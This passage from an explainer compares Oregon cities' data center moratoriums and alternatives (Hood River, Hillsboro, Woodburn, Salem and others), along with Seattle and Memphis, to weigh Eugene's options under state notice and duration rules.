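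The permit pause is meant to last until legislators have had a chance to act. But it could expire before a new law takes effect, because Oregon laws generally start on January 1 of the following year unless the bill sets another date. If legislators passed a moratorium in June 2027 without setting an earlier date, both of Kotek's pauses could expire about six months before it began. Legislators can avoid this with an emergency clause, which makes a law take effect immediately, or the governor could extend the pauses.

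Legislators have political reasons to pass legislation. Nearly two-thirds of likely Oregon voters favored a temporary ban in a poll commissioned by OPB, compared with nearly half who supported a pause in the national poll by Milltown Partners. By late October, both major candidates for governor supported a moratorium.

### Three cities that adopted a pause

Hood River, a small city on the Columbia River, adopted a data center moratorium three months before Hillsboro did, though Hillsboro's is often called Oregon's first, including in *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026).

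| | Hood River | Hillsboro | Woodburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2026 | April 27 | July 27 | September 14 |
| Trigger | A zoning code under revision | Rapid growth and tax breaks | Residents' requests and a company's interest |
| Stated reason | No rules for data centers | Time to study their effects | Doubts about water and other city services |
| First period | 248 days | 120 days | 120 days |
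| Result by early December | Renewed in November | New zoning adopted; no report of the extension vote | Still in force |

Hillsboro had the most data center development to pause. Its code had treated data centers as "Industrial Services," so developers could build them wherever the city allowed that category. At a work session on June 9, the council told staff to explore a separate definition, tighter zoning and closer review of projects' effects on utilities and the environment, according to the City of Hillsboro. The council unanimously adopted the moratorium 48 days later, on July 27. To meet the state's 45-day notice rule, staff would have had to send the notice by June 12. Eugene could move about as quickly after its own work session if councilors knew what they wanted.

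In October the Hillsboro council unanimously approved new zoning rules on where data centers can go and how developers must seek approval, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). A second set, planned for the winter and spring, could cover building height, buffers and green building requirements. The city wants to finish its studies first so that these standards are based on evidence and can "withstand legal challenges," according to its *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro* (2026).

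The moratorium was due to expire on November 24, and the council scheduled a November 17 vote on extending it until late May 2027. No outlet had reported the result by early December. The city's project page still described an extension as something the council "could" do. The council may not have extended the moratorium, or the page may have been out of date.

Hillsboro's October zoning applies whether or not the moratorium lapses. If the council kept the acreage caps that staff had proposed, only about 29 acres remain for new stand-alone data centers. A lapse would let developers compete for that land before the city had finished its design and environmental standards, but most of Hillsboro would stay closed to them.

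Woodburn's council declared a 120-day moratorium on the same evening that residents filled Eugene's City Hall. The moratorium stops the city from accepting, reviewing or approving permits and proposals for new "data storage, processing, and information technology centers," a use its development code already defines, according to City of Woodburn's *Woodburn Declares A 120-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Woodburn therefore did not have to write a new definition, but Eugene probably would. If the moratorium took effect that night, it will expire in mid-January unless the council extends it.

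City Manager Scott Derickson told OPB that one data center's water needs "could exceed" what the city was able to supply. It was also unclear whether Woodburn's water plan allowed the city to commit that much. The moratorium's 120-day period is the limit for one based on compelling need, so the council probably used that ground and cited water as one of the harms. A moratorium based on a formal water shortage would have required firmer figures than Derickson gave.

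Nobody had applied to build a data center in Woodburn when its council adopted a moratorium. Verrus had looked at the city but told OPB it had no near-term plans there. Woodburn is the closest Oregon parallel to Eugene, which also has a known prospect but no building application. The adoption of Woodburn's moratorium does not establish that the council's findings would survive an appeal.

Hood River considered a pause on data centers even though it had no parcel big enough for a standard one. Gorge Radio reported that Councilor Anna Cavaleri called the proposal "a solution looking for a problem" but voted to bring it forward. Another speaker conceded that there was not "a ton of land" for data centers but added that "that doesn't mean there's no land," according to Columbia Gorge News.

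A pause has few drawbacks when nobody wants to build, but Hood River's version would be a poor model for Eugene. The council adopted it two weeks after asking staff for a draft, so the city did not give the required 45 days' notice unless it had notified the state by mid-March, before that request. The pause also ran until December 31, more than twice the 120 days allowed for compelling need on urban land. No developer had much reason to appeal in Hood River, but a buyer with a contract for 200 acres in Eugene would have a very good reason to do so.

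The code update that was supposed to justify the pause was due by the fall, but in November the council renewed the moratorium. Walker's *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council* described it as "largely symbolic." Symbolic pauses can still show legislators a community's position, but they are less useful as evidence that a city has a legal case.

### Cities that took other routes

Salem's dispute began with the state land that Kotek withdrew from sale. On July 27 the city council voted to explore a ban on nondisclosure agreements with data center companies, according to Salem Reporter's *Salem council votes to explore banning NDAs with data center companies* (2026). In August it voted unanimously to begin adopting a moratorium. By mid-September OPB listed Salem among the cities with a temporary ban, but if the city sent its notice after the August vote, the 45-day notice period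 would have run until late September. Salem also scheduled three town halls on data centers, which would give residents more time for discussion than Eugene's 90 minutes of public comment.

Portland councilors have also taken up nondisclosure agreements and a possible moratorium. Eugene, with its September order, moved faster than either city on secrecy.

Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, chose not to adopt a formal pause. Its commissioners agreed to draft a resolution acknowledging residents' concerns and established what they called "a de facto moratorium," according to Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. If county staff began delaying applications, a developer could quote that phrase to argue that the county had imposed a moratorium without the required notice and findings.

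As in Hood River, there was little chance that anyone could build a large data center in Beaverton or Tigard. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban but did not pursue a moratorium, and Tigard told its staff to stop work on the issue. Beaverton's choice is easier to defend than Hood River's, because a resolution lets a council state its view without having to prove that development would cause irrevocable harm.

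### Do local pauses send data centers elsewhere?

In September, Morrow County officials expected data center construction there to continue. David Sykes, who chairs the county commission, told OPB that the state could do what it wanted with its own land but that decisions about private property belonged to local government. Tamra Mabbott, the county planner, did not think any of the planned data centers involved state land.

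They were right about the September order, but the October order weakened their argument because it works through pollution permits, which projects on private land can also need. Umatilla's council declared an emergency over the permit pause, hoping to persuade Kotek to reverse the pause, rally other data center towns or prepare for legal action. Unlike at Eugene's meeting, only three residents spoke, two of whom had concerns about data centers.

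When cities act one at a time, companies can take their projects elsewhere. In September, while Hillsboro was refusing applications, Morrow County already had many data centers and was willing to consider more. Oregon's moratorium law accounts for this problem by requiring a city to weigh the effects of a moratorium on its neighbors.

There is much less evidence that Oregon's pauses have caused any projects to move. Amazon had been building in eastern Oregon for 15 years before Hillsboro acted, so its latest proposal in Boardman is not a sign of displacement. Verrus's interest in Woodburn is more suggestive, because OPB featured the company in its coverage of Salem's moratorium and Woodburn is less than 20 miles up the highway from Salem. But companies often compare several cities at once, and Verrus may have looked at Woodburn before Salem's council acted.

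It is unclear whether other cities' pauses sent developers to Eugene. EWEB reported inquiries about large loads in July 2025, nine months before Hood River acted. Kloos filed his request six weeks after Hillsboro's first work session on data centers, but by then his client already had the Hynix campus under contract and had probably started looking earlier.

Some data centers can move more easily than others. A company that serves customers around Portland, or that needs the trans-Pacific cables that connect in Hillsboro, has good reason to stay nearby. A company training AI models mainly needs land and a lot of electricity, so it can consider sites hundreds of miles apart. A hyperscale project that Eugene turned away could therefore end up in another county or state.

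Whether that matters depends on why a resident opposes the project. Someone who lives near the Hynix plant would avoid the noise and exhaust if the same building went up in Boardman instead. A resident worried about regional power shortages would gain almost nothing, and one who wants to slow the AI industry would gain only whatever delay and expense the move caused. Those two have more reason to work for a statewide or regional limit than for a rule in Eugene alone. For now, Kotek's permit pause makes it harder to move a large project within Oregon, but it doesn't stop one from going to another state.

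### Seattle, Memphis and Eugene's own position

Seattle adopted a one-year emergency moratorium after companies asked the city-owned electric utility about serving 369 megawatts of data centers, according to the Seattle City Council. Washington law makes this much easier than Oregon's does. A local government there can impose a moratorium at once and hold the hearing within 60 days, according to Walker and Zeigenfuss, who reported that Skamania County adopted one in August after eight people spoke in favor. Under Washington's law, Eugene's council could have adopted a moratorium on September 14.

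Memphis, which also owns its utility, chose a shorter moratorium than Seattle's. Elon Musk's company xAI had already built one of the world's largest AI data centers in Memphis, so a pause there could affect only later projects. Eugene can still set its rules before anyone builds a large data center.

Eugene has less need for a pause than Hillsboro did and would have a harder time justifying one. Unlike Hillsboro's, its council can't cite dozens of buildings or a rush of new projects as evidence of harm, because Eugene has three small data centers and no known applications for more. Its planners have also said that the zone most at issue doesn't allow data centers, while Hillsboro's code had been allowing them.

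Eugene has a large empty plant and a substation, which Hood River lacks, and a buyer has asked about using them. Eugene also owns its utility, EWEB, unlike Hillsboro, where Portland General Electric supplies the power and the state now sets terms for large customers. Eugene's voters elect the people who would set those terms at EWEB, and can press them for long contracts and minimum payments whatever the City Council does about zoning.

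Requests to Seattle's electric company gave the city council a specific number of megawatts to respond to. EWEB could give Eugene's council similar information by publishing how many inquiries it has received and their total size, without naming the companies. Oregon law wouldn't let Eugene treat a lack of electricity as a shortage of public facilities, but the figures would help councilors judge whether they are preparing for one unusual buyer or for many.
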